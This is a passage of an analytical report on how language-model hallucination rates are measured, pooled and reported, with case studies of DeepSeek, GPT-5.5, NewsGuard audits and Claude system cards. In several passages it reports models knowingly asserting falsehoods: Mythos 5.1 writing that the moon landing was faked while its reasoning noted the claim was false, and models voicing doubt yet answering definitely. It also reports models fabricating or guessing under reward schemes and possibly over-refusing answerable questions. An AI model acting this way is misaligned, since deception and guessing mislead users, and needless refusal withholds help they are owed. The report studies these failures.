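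### Three explanations

A popular explanation is that reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer encourages guessing, just as ordinary accuracy scoring does. The research group Transluce suggested in 2025 that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o-series models might be responsible for some of those models' false claims. This explanation predicts fewer abstentions and more fabrication on closed-book and unanswerable questions. It implies little about summaries, where the model is given the source text.

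Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, directly tested whether reasoning training raises hallucination rates. They trained four open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, then gave them word problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. After ordinary training, the models declined to answer between 0% and 8% of these problems. Song and colleagues then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Three of the models now declined 79% to 85% of the time, while the fourth, a small mathematics model, declined 4% of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 10 points on one small contest set and by no more than 5 on the other tests.

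So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models guess if it rewards them for admitting ignorance. However, the three successful models may have become too reluctant to answer factual questions. They also declined 70% to 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but the tests of answerable questions covered only mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

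Other work also suggests that the reward matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that must decide whether a program contains a bug. Two reward schemes that gave the same average reward at the start of training led to opposite results. In one of them, a program checked the evidence for a bug before giving the reward. Small differences in reward like this can have large effects, and may help explain why one reasoning model rarely abstains while another, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstains on half of SimpleQA.

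There are also signs that reasoning models often guess even when they register uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues found that some models expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to act on that distinction.

Rewards can't be the whole explanation, though. Fu and colleagues list R1 Distill and s1 as models trained only by imitation, so the 24% drop in abstention in AbstentionBench's main comparison occurred without any reinforcement learning on those models. They may have learned to abstain less from the examples they were trained to imitate.

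A simpler explanation is that reasoning models write longer answers, which contain more claims. If so, the number of false claims per answer should rise, but the share of claims that are false should stay about the same, and error rates on questions with a one-word answer shouldn't change. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this explanation well. From low to high effort, the number of claims that Fan and colleagues checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454 and the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to 651, while the share hardly changed. The full increase may be larger because they capped the number of claims checked per answer. The results for GPT-5.2 don't fit, since it also made more claims with reasoning, but the number of hallucinated claims fell by about a third. Length also can't explain the errors on SimpleQA, where each response contains a single answer.

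The remaining explanation is that some training recipes concentrate on mathematics and code and neglect other skills. If so, models should disobey instructions, give muddled answers and fail to abstain when they should, mostly when their training recipe is narrow. The results of Fu and colleagues support this, as do the models in Yao and colleagues' study that got stuck in loops after reinforcement learning alone. But models don't always lose the ability to follow instructions. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B fully obeyed them 59% of the time instead of 44%, though it solved fewer problems. The trouble seems to come at least partly from the long stretch of reasoning between the instruction and the answer.

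The true facts R1 added to its summaries fit this last explanation best, because the prompt told it to use only the article. But R1 scored only 2 points below V3 on IFEval, so a general decline in following instructions is unlikely to explain the whole gap on Vectara's test.

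## Combining the categories into one rate

Anyone who wants a single verdict on a new model has to combine its different kinds of error. A pooled rate does this by weighting the error rate on each kind of task by how common that task is in the test. If *w*ₖ is the share of tasks in category *k*, and *r*ₖ is the model's error rate on them, the pooled rate is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ.

The sum has a clear meaning only if every *r*ₖ uses the same unit. If one category is measured over claims and another over answers, as in HalluHard's headline average, *R* isn't the probability of any specific event.

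The shares can matter more than the error rates. Suppose a tester gives an older model one mix of tasks and, a year later, gives its successor a mix with more hard questions:

| Kind of task | Error rate, old → new | Share of tasks, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 4% → 3% | 50% → 20% |
| Detailed instructions | 15% → 12% | 30% → 30% |
| Obscure factual questions | 40% → 32% | 20% → 50% |
| Pooled rate | 14.5% → 20.2% | |

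The newer model does better on every kind of task, but its pooled rate is 5.7 percentage points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. To see where the rise comes from, the tester can split it into two parts:

change in *R* = Σ (average *w*ₖ × change in *r*ₖ) + Σ (average *r*ₖ × change in *w*ₖ),

where each average is the midpoint of the old and new values. The first sum is the effect of changed error rates, which is −4.05 points here. The second is the effect of changed shares, which is +9.75 points. Together they give exactly 5.7.

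The better error rates lower *R* by 3.0 points if the old shares are held fixed and by 5.1 points if the new shares are. Both figures are defensible, and using the midpoint method, which averages them, is a convention. In this example, all three methods show that the model improved, which is not visible in the pooled rate.

Each category's share of the questions often changes in practice. Artificial Analysis, for example, cut the share of easy questions in AA-Omniscience to zero, which lowered most models' scores. In everyday use, people probably give harder tasks to better models, so a company that measured errors across all its users' conversations could find a higher rate even though its model had improved.

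### Errors that belong to two categories

The formula is accurate only if each error belongs to one category, but many belong to several. Suppose the press release about the bridge gives its opening date as 1932, the user asks for a summary that uses only the press release, and the model writes 1941. That date is false, contradicts the press release and breaks the instruction. A tester who adds up the rates for fabrication, unfaithfulness and non-compliance will count it three times.

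To count each answer once, the tester has to subtract the overlap. With two categories, the share of answers with at least one error is

share with a false statement + share with an unsupported statement − share with both.

Adding the two rates without subtracting the overlap can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose 10 of an older model's 100 summaries contain a false statement, 10 contain an unsupported one, and 9 contain both. The rates add up to 20%, but only 11 summaries contain either kind of statement. Of a newer model's 100 summaries, 6 contain a false statement, 8 contain an unsupported one, and only 1 contains both, perhaps because the model repeats mistakes in the articles and adds true details of its own. The combined rate falls from 20% to 14% when the two are simply added, but the share of summaries with either kind of statement rises from 11% to 13%.

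NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a finding by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, failed to support about one in nine factual claims. A small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Because the categories overlap, adding a separate fabrication rate to the one in nine would count the fabricated claims twice. Reporting the one in nine as the fabrication rate would be a much bigger mistake, because most of the unsupported claims were not fabricated.

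### From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's two models are a good test of pooling because published results for them cover all three categories. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's report on its reasoning model, gives the share of SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly and the share of IFEval prompts in which it followed every instruction. The table converts both to failure rates and adds Vectara's summarization results from two graders.

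| Category | Measure | V3 | R1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | SimpleQA questions not answered correctly | 75.1% | 69.9% | −5.2 |
| Unfaithfulness | Summaries, Vectara's classifier | 3.9% | 14.3% | +10.4 |
| Unfaithfulness | Summaries, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.4% | +1.4 |
| Non-compliance | IFEval prompts not fully followed | 13.9% | 16.7% | +2.8 |

The first row isn't a good measure of fabrication, because it combines wrong answers with abstentions and DeepSeek published only the share of correct answers. R1's share of correct answers was 5.2 points higher than V3's. Its share of wrong answers would be 4.8 points higher than V3's if it abstained 10 points less often, but 5.2 points lower if both models abstained equally often.

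So the direction of the pooled rate depends on a number that is missing. It is still possible to work out what that number would have to be. The next table gives each category an equal share and shows when R1's pooled rate would be higher than V3's:

| Errors counted | With Vectara's classifier | With the panel of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication only | Higher if abstentions fell by more than 5.2 points | The same |
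| Fabrication and unfaithfulness | Higher unless abstentions rose by more than 5.2 points | Higher if abstentions fell by more than 3.8 points |
| All three | Higher unless abstentions rose by more than 8.0 points | Higher if abstentions fell by more than 1.0 point |

If only fabrication counts, it is unknown whether R1 looks worse. Once unfaithfulness also counts, R1 probably looks worse with the classifier, because its abstentions would have to rise noticeably to prevent that, and AbstentionBench found that reasoning training tends to reduce abstention. However, AbstentionBench tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers, not R1 itself. With the panel, the direction is uncertain under both broader definitions, although a small drop in abstentions would be enough to make R1 look worse when all three categories count.

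Equal shares are an arbitrary choice. If every SimpleQA question not answered correctly counts as an error and the classifier judges the summaries, R1 does worse on the combined tasks only when factual questions make up less than two thirds of them. If the panel judges the summaries, that threshold drops to about a fifth.

Other results in *DeepSeek-R1* show how much the comparison depends on the test chosen for each category. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, the share of correct answers fell from 68.0% for V3 to 63.7% for R1, whereas it rose on the English version. On FRAMES, which DeepSeek uses to test how well models answer from long documents, R1 scored 82.5% and V3 73.3%. A correct answer isn't necessarily faithful to the documents, but a tester who chose FRAMES to represent work with supplied texts would see an improvement where Vectara saw a decline.

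The 2.8-point increase in non-compliance is roughly 15 of IFEval's about 500 prompts, so it could be chance. The increase also depends on treating V3 as the older model. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the same base model by reinforcement learning alone, and R1-Zero failed to follow the instructions fully in 53.4% of the prompts. R1's rate is far lower than that.

### Two measures of GPT-5.5

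The launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 led to a public disagreement about which measure to trust. Artificial Analysis had reported that the model's guessing rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%. In *GPT-5.5*, a discussion of the launch on the technology forum Hacker News, one user called this "huge" and pointed out that Anthropic's Opus was at 36%.

An OpenAI employee replied with several defenses, which they admitted were biased. The main one was that results had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on an internal OpenAI test made from ChatGPT prompts that had previously elicited hallucinations. The employee also noted that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and that the benchmark doesn't allow web search or give credit for a hedged guess. Another objection was that a model that asks clarifying questions will score better even if it is just as likely to hallucinate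 after the user replies.

These are fair points about what the benchmark covers, but they don't explain the gap with Opus, which answered the same questions under the same rules, also without search.

Both sides can be right, because a company can improve steadily on its own test and still be behind a competitor on someone else's. The 86% comes from a test that compares GPT-5.5 with its rivals, while the employee compared OpenAI's models with one another on a different set of prompts.

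OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same internal test. Like the later test of GPT-6 Astra, it uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and OpenAI warns that these are "not a representative slice of all production traffic". GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often, which OpenAI explains by noting that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

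Taken literally, the first figure requires that at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%. If so, and if errors are independent, an increase of about a quarter in the number of claims per response would explain why the answer-level rate hardly moved. Users would then get many more true claims per response and almost as many false ones as before. "Improving substantially" reasonably describes the claim-level result but not the answer-level one.

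As with Astra, selecting such prompts can exaggerate progress. It can even hide a decline, because the test leaves out any new mistakes. Suppose an older model gets 100 of 1,000 prompts wrong, and the developer keeps those 100 as a test. A newer model gets 50 of them right but fails on 70 others that the older model answered correctly. The error rate falls from 100% to 50% on the test but rises from 10% to 12% on the full thousand.

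Running the older model again on the selected prompts helps a little, since some of its failures happened by chance and won't recur. OpenAI seems to do this, because it takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models. But the collection still lacks prompts that only the newer model gets wrong, and errors that no user noticed, which may be the most convincing ones. If the collection contains more failures from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.4, the first step in the series will be more exaggerated than the second.

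The system card also includes a test on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use, where the category "fabricated facts" was more common for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspects that the way it removes personal details from conversations causes false alarms and may affect the two models differently. That explanation is plausible, and OpenAI said it would investigate, but until it settles the question, the flagged prompts are poor evidence that GPT-5.5 makes fewer false statements than GPT-5.4 in everyday use.

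### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories online, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of their responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). Over the same period, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%.

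Each audit in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* uses ten false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, NewsGuard writes three prompts: one in the voice of an innocent user, one that treats the claim as true, and one in the voice of someone deliberately trying to produce misinformation. Analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious counts as misinformation.

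The published shares are enough to calculate the rest:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate (false claims and non-responses) | 49% | 35% |
| Error rate on attempts | 26% | 35% |

The fail rate fell by 14 points while the share of false claims rose by 17. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged this in its press release but wrote in the subheading that the "average fail rate" had doubled. In the subheading, the term meant only false claims, but in the text it also included non-responses.

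For every hundred prompts, the chatbots answered 31 more than before, with 14 more debunks and 17 more false claims. The change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA was similar, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. For news, where a confident falsehood can spread, a false answer probably does at least as much harm as a correct one does good. By that standard, the chatbots did worse in August than before.

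The comparison of two Augusts is unreliable, however, because NewsGuard chooses new claims for each audit. NewsGuard (2025) found false claims in 28% of responses in June 2025 and non-responses in 12%, a fail rate of 40%. In July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), false claims fell to 20% and non-responses to 5%, a fail rate of 25%. The share of false claims then rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as in the whole year from August 2024. The July audit covered 11 chatbots and the August audit ten, but the choice of claims probably explains more of the jump. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary report a month earlier, the headline figure might have been a rise from 18% to 20%.

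The fall in non-responses is easier to believe. NewsGuard links it to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to unreliable sites. Errors repeated from those sites are hard to classify under the usual categories. If a chatbot accurately repeats a false story from a propaganda site, its statement is false but would pass a test of faithfulness, because the page it found supports the statement.

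The false-claim share has since fallen from its August 2025 level. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. That is about the same as in June 2025, so the figures don't establish a trend in either direction.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a different test, with 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The failure rate of about one quarter can't be added to NewsGuard's series, because the test had no prompts from users trying to produce misinformation and counted "muddled" answers as well as complete failures. When NPR compared the chatbots with search engines, it counted only answers that didn't challenge the false story at all. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results.

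### Trends by category

The table below leaves out NewsGuard's audits because the claims changed each time. It includes only pairs of models evaluated on the same test. For closed-book questions, the fabrication column uses the error rate on all questions, so GPT-5.5 counts as an improvement on GPT-5 despite its higher guessing rate. "Unknown" means none of the tests discussed so far compared the two models in that category, or abstention data is missing. No pair has a known trend in all four categories, so these results can't produce a complete pooled trend for any pair.

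| Comparison | Fabrication | Unfaithfulness | Non-compliance | Input hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 → o3 | Up | Up | Unknown | Unknown |
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | Down | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| o3 → GPT-5 with reasoning | Down | Down | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Unknown | Up, mostly true additions | Up slightly | Unknown |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | Down | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
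| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Mythos 5 | Up on three of four tests | Unknown | Unknown | Up |
| Claude Mythos 5 → Claude Mythos 5.1 | Up | Unknown | Down | Down, under a broader definition |

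## Reporting each category separately

More than half of the cells in that table are "unknown", mostly because nobody has published figures that count the same kind of error in the same way for both models. But several testers report some categories separately, and their practice is a good starting point for a fuller report.

### What testers already report

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave separate results for closed-book questions, false premises, input hallucinations and honesty under pressure. Anthropic measured honesty under pressure with MASK, a public benchmark. MASK tests whether pressure from a user or a system prompt (the standing instructions from the business running the model) makes a model contradict its own stated belief, which is closer to lying than to making a mistake.

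In September, reporting the categories separately revealed two opposite changes that a single honesty score could have averaged out. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and earlier messages less than previous models did, but had a lower honesty rate on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the system prompt asked for it, Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids, while noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but "low-harm".

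Both cards have gaps. The honesty section of the April card includes no test of summaries, doesn't name the grader, and gives the number of prompts only for input hallucinations. The September card gives the number of MASK prompts (904) but has no section on false premises. It also reports a net score of 57 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, but not the number of questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported 600 when it launched the benchmark. If Anthropic asked each of those 600 questions once, the margin of error is 4 to 7 points either way, depending on how often the model abstained.

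Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length next to its hallucination rate. In a copy of the August 2025 leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 1.1%. But its answer rate was 89.5%, so its hallucination rate leaves out roughly one article in ten. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro both had a rate of 0.8%, but o3-mini-high's summaries were 29% longer, so it wrote more text for each hallucinated summary. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of each model's flagged summaries contained only benign additions, which turned out to matter most for DeepSeek-R1.

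Kim and colleagues want researchers to report confabulation, semantic illusion and expressed uncertainty separately, so that they can tell which kind of error an improvement reduced. They recommend testing about ten rewordings of each question, with little or no randomness in the model's answers, and publishing a curve that shows how the labels settle as the tester adds rewordings. But a model that fails on 10% of questions and one that fails on 60% could have the same share of each label, so researchers also need to report the share of right answers. The scheme also leaves out most summaries and long reports.

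### The hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI twice changed the hallucination rate it had published for Astra. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy then told Forlini that the system card provides "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. "It doesn't even include the number of test items," they said. They added that a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions to get higher scores, and that "it's better for their marketing".

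The criticism of the card is fair. OpenAI devoted two short paragraphs and a chart to hallucinations. The text explains where the prompts came from and what the test measures, but it doesn't give the number of prompts, identify the grader or report how well the grader agreed with people.

Knowing the number of prompts would help explain the changes. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. If the two versions of the figures came from separate runs, chance could easily account for Astra's change on 300 prompts, but probably not on 1,000. Both models' rates fell by 2 to 3 points at the same time, which looks more like a change of grader or settings than chance, but outsiders can't check. The gap between the models also depends on the version, with Astra's rate 66% lower than Sol's in the original figures and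 79% lower in the revised ones.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". For a hallucination rate of 4.2%, that noise could be nearly as large as the rate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the late changes, but he would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. Reporting these changes would take very little effort.

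### A minimum report

For each category of error, a tester should publish at least:

1. The definition of the error, and whether a higher figure is better or worse.
2. The unit: question, claim, answer or summary.
3. How the tester chose the prompts, and how many there were.
4. The number of correct, wrong and abstained responses.
5. The tools the model had and its reasoning level.
6. The grader, and how often it agrees with people.
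7. Benign and harmful errors, counted separately.
8. A confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that would fit the result reasonably well.

Anthropic's April card shows why it helps to say whether higher is better. Anthropic captioned its chart of false premises "Dishonesty rate", although the bars showed how often models were honest. Mythos Preview had the best score, 80.0%, so it appeared to be the most dishonest model. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a LessWrong forum post, drew attention to the caption. Its writer worried that future AI models would train on the mistake and draw false conclusions about Claude.

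News reports often omit the unit used to calculate a hallucination rate. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated "in about 30 percent of cases" on HalluHard. A "case" could be a cited claim or a whole answer. The article did specify that the model used web search, which is just as important because search halved the rate.

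Readers need the counts so that they can calculate any of the three closed-book rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. On ECLeKTic, a Google test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, the model got 12.1% wrong and was unsure on 55.2%. Its guessing rate was therefore 68% on 100Q-Hard and 18% on ECLeKTic. A reader who saw only one of these rates would get a misleading idea of how readily the model guesses.

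The grader's agreement with people matters because a larger test doesn't lower the grader's error rate. Suppose a model hallucinates in 4% of its answers, and the grader catches all of these but also flags 2% of the clean answers. The reported rate will be about 5.9%, and adding more prompts will make that figure look more precise without bringing it closer to 4%.

Whenever a test changes, the tester should run older models on the new version and publish both sets of results. Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience v1.1, charting models' net scores on both versions. It also compared the public questions with the private ones across 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that companies had trained their models on the public questions. If a company has withdrawn an old model, the tester can still use a new grader on its stored answers,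 as Vectara apparently did when it replaced its classifier.

### One report filled in

The next table gives this report for Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's April card and the chart values in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The confidence intervals are calculated from the counts.

| | 100Q-Hard | False premises | Missing tools | Missing material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Wrong answer | Rejecting the premise when asked directly, but accepting it when the question assumes it | Inventing a tool's output | Inventing the missing material |
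| Unit | Question | Premise, asked in two ways | Prompt | Prompt |
| Number | Not stated | Not stated | 500 | 500 |
| Correct or honest | 60.1% | 80.0% | 84.8% (424) | 93.8% (469) |
| Wrong | 27.0% | 20.0% | 15.2% (76) | 6.2% (31) |
| Abstained | 12.9% | Not stated | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Tools | None | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| Reasoning level | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
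| Grader and its agreement with people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Benign errors | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| 95% confidence interval for the error rate | Unknown | Unknown | 12% to 19% | 4% to 9% |

If 100Q-Hard has a hundred questions, as its name suggests, the interval for its error rate runs from about 19% to 36%. If a newer model got 20% of the same questions wrong, that would not be good evidence of an improvement.

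The table has no column for unfaithfulness to a supplied text because the honesty section doesn't test it. Mythos Preview could have become much better or worse at summarising documents without changing these figures. Still, this is one of the fuller published reports, and Anthropic could probably fill most of the empty cells from records it already has. Counting benign errors separately would take more work, because someone would have to read the wrong answers.

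### The statistical cost

Dividing a test into categories leaves fewer items in each, which makes differences harder to detect. To compare two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of items each model needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For error rates of 4% and 5%, the formula gives about 6,700 items per model.

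If a tester divides 6,700 items equally among four categories, the chance of detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 4% and 5% falls from 80% overall to about 29% within any one category. The test could still reliably detect a fall from 5% to about 3% within a category. Vectara's old leaderboard, which used 831 articles to calculate the rates, had only about a 16% chance of telling 4% from 5%. The new one, which Vectara says has over 7,700 articles, is large enough for that comparison overall, but not within law or medicine alone.

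Anthropic's input hallucination tests have the same problem. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports a score of 91.8% for Opus 4.7 on the missing-material prompts, compared with 93.8% for Mythos Preview. With 500 prompts, that is 41 failures against 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 2,600 prompts per model.

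Checking several categories also raises the chance of a false alarm. If two models are equally good in four independent categories, there is a 19% chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5% level. Testing each category at about the 1.25% level reduces the overall risk to 5%, but it raises the number of items needed in each from 6,700 to about 9,600.

Testers can compare two models with far fewer items if they give both models the same ones and publish which ones each model failed. Suppose the error rates are 4% and 5%, and both models fail on the same 3% of items. These shared failures don't help to separate the models, so the comparison depends on the 1% that only the better model fails and the 2% that only the worse one fails. About 2,400 items are enough to detect the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic already run several models on the same prompts, so they could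 publish the overlap without new testing.

When a test uses long answers, counting claims can make the sample look larger than it is, because false claims tend to cluster in the same answers. The confidence interval should therefore be calculated with the answer as the sampled item, even when the rate is per claim.

Pooling the categories makes a small change easier to detect, but reporting them separately is still better because a pooled rate can't show whether the model invents fewer facts or just follows more instructions. A tester with a limited budget could spend most of it on the categories where errors do the most harm and report wide confidence intervals for the rest.

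### Whether buyers need one number

Businesses choosing a model can calculate a single score from the separate rates. They multiply each error rate by how often that kind of task comes up and by how much harm an error does, then add the results. This gives a pooled rate weighted by harm as well as frequency. It also answers the most practical objection to separate reporting, which is that a buyer has to pick one model and may not be able to tell which is best from a list of separate rates.

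Buyers should decide for themselves how much weight to give each category, because the model that does better can depend on the category. For two Claude models from the April card, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher honesty rate than Claude Haiku 4.5 on false premises (76.0% versus 56.7%) but a lower one on MASK (90.3% versus 95.4%).

Suppose a tutoring service and a publisher each expect equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt. The tutoring service considers both kinds of error equally harmful. The publisher counts a MASK failure as ten times as harmful, because its editors catch most false premises, but it would be badly embarrassed if its chatbot asserted something the model had already identified as false.

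| Per 100 prompts of each kind | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on false premises | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| Failures on MASK | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Harm to the tutoring service | 47.9 | 33.7 |
| Harm to the publisher | 89.3 | 121.0 |

The tutoring service should choose Opus and the publisher should choose Haiku. The ranking changes when a MASK failure is about 3.8 times as harmful as accepting a false premise. Any single published average would rank the models the same way for both buyers, so the ranking would be wrong for one of them.

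The weights don't need to be exact. They are guesses, and few buyers could defend "ten times" over "five times", but the publisher would choose Haiku with either. Any buyer who cared only about these two tests would choose Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6, because it did better on both. If small changes in the weights change a buyer's choice, the models are about equally good for that buyer's purpose. A leaderboard could still publish a default average for people who don't want to choose weights, as long as it also published the weights it used and the separate rates.

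### Whether people can agree on the categories

Separate rates also depend on graders sorting errors consistently, and people often disagree. FaithBench's expert annotators agreed less when they could also choose "benign" or "questionable". If graders draw the line between benign and harmful errors differently from one year to the next, both rates can change even though the model stays the same.

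However, pooling doesn't remove this disagreement when people also disagree about whether something is an error. Annotators of a pooled test still have to decide whether to count the steel frame, and readers never learn that the decision was close. A better approach is to publish a separate count of disputed cases. If annotators agree that 3% of summaries contain a harmful error and disagree about another 4%, the tester can report a range of 3% to 7%. A newer model whose range is 1% to 2% is clearly better, but one whose range is 2% to 8% may not be.

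Many categories also don't need annotators to sort errors. When Anthropic asks a model to read a file that doesn't exist, the prompt determines that an invented file is an input hallucination. Kim and colleagues' labels follow from the model's answers to the rewordings. Disagreement between annotators is hardest to avoid in tests on ordinary conversations, where one answer can contain several kinds of error. Graders can give such an answer more than one label, as long as the tester publishes the overlaps.

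### Whether more figures invite selective quotation

With more figures to choose from, a company can more easily find a flattering one. If a new model is no better than the old one in any of four categories, and each measured rate is independently as likely to fall by chance as to rise, there is a 94% chance that at least one rate will fall. The company can then put that rate in its announcement.

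Journalists can blur the categories unintentionally. The headline figure in *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* appears to come from MASK alone, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 92% of the model's answers are true. The article also counts ignored instructions as input hallucination, but Anthropic's definition in the Mythos Preview card didn't include them.

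This objection is partly right, and confidence intervals alone won't solve the problem. Companies should commit to a list of categories before testing a model and report all of them, in the same order, with every release. When they replace a test, they should run both the old and new versions for at least one release. Anthropic's September card didn't do this for the input hallucination prompts, on which Mythos 5 had done worse than Opus 4.8, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 improved on them.

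A single rate doesn't prevent selective quotation either, since a company can still choose the denominator, the reasoning level and the older model for comparison. With separate rates, critics can at least find the figures that an announcement left out. Anthropic made this easy in September when the opening summary of its Mythos 5.1 card listed the categories in which the model had got worse alongside those in which it had improved.
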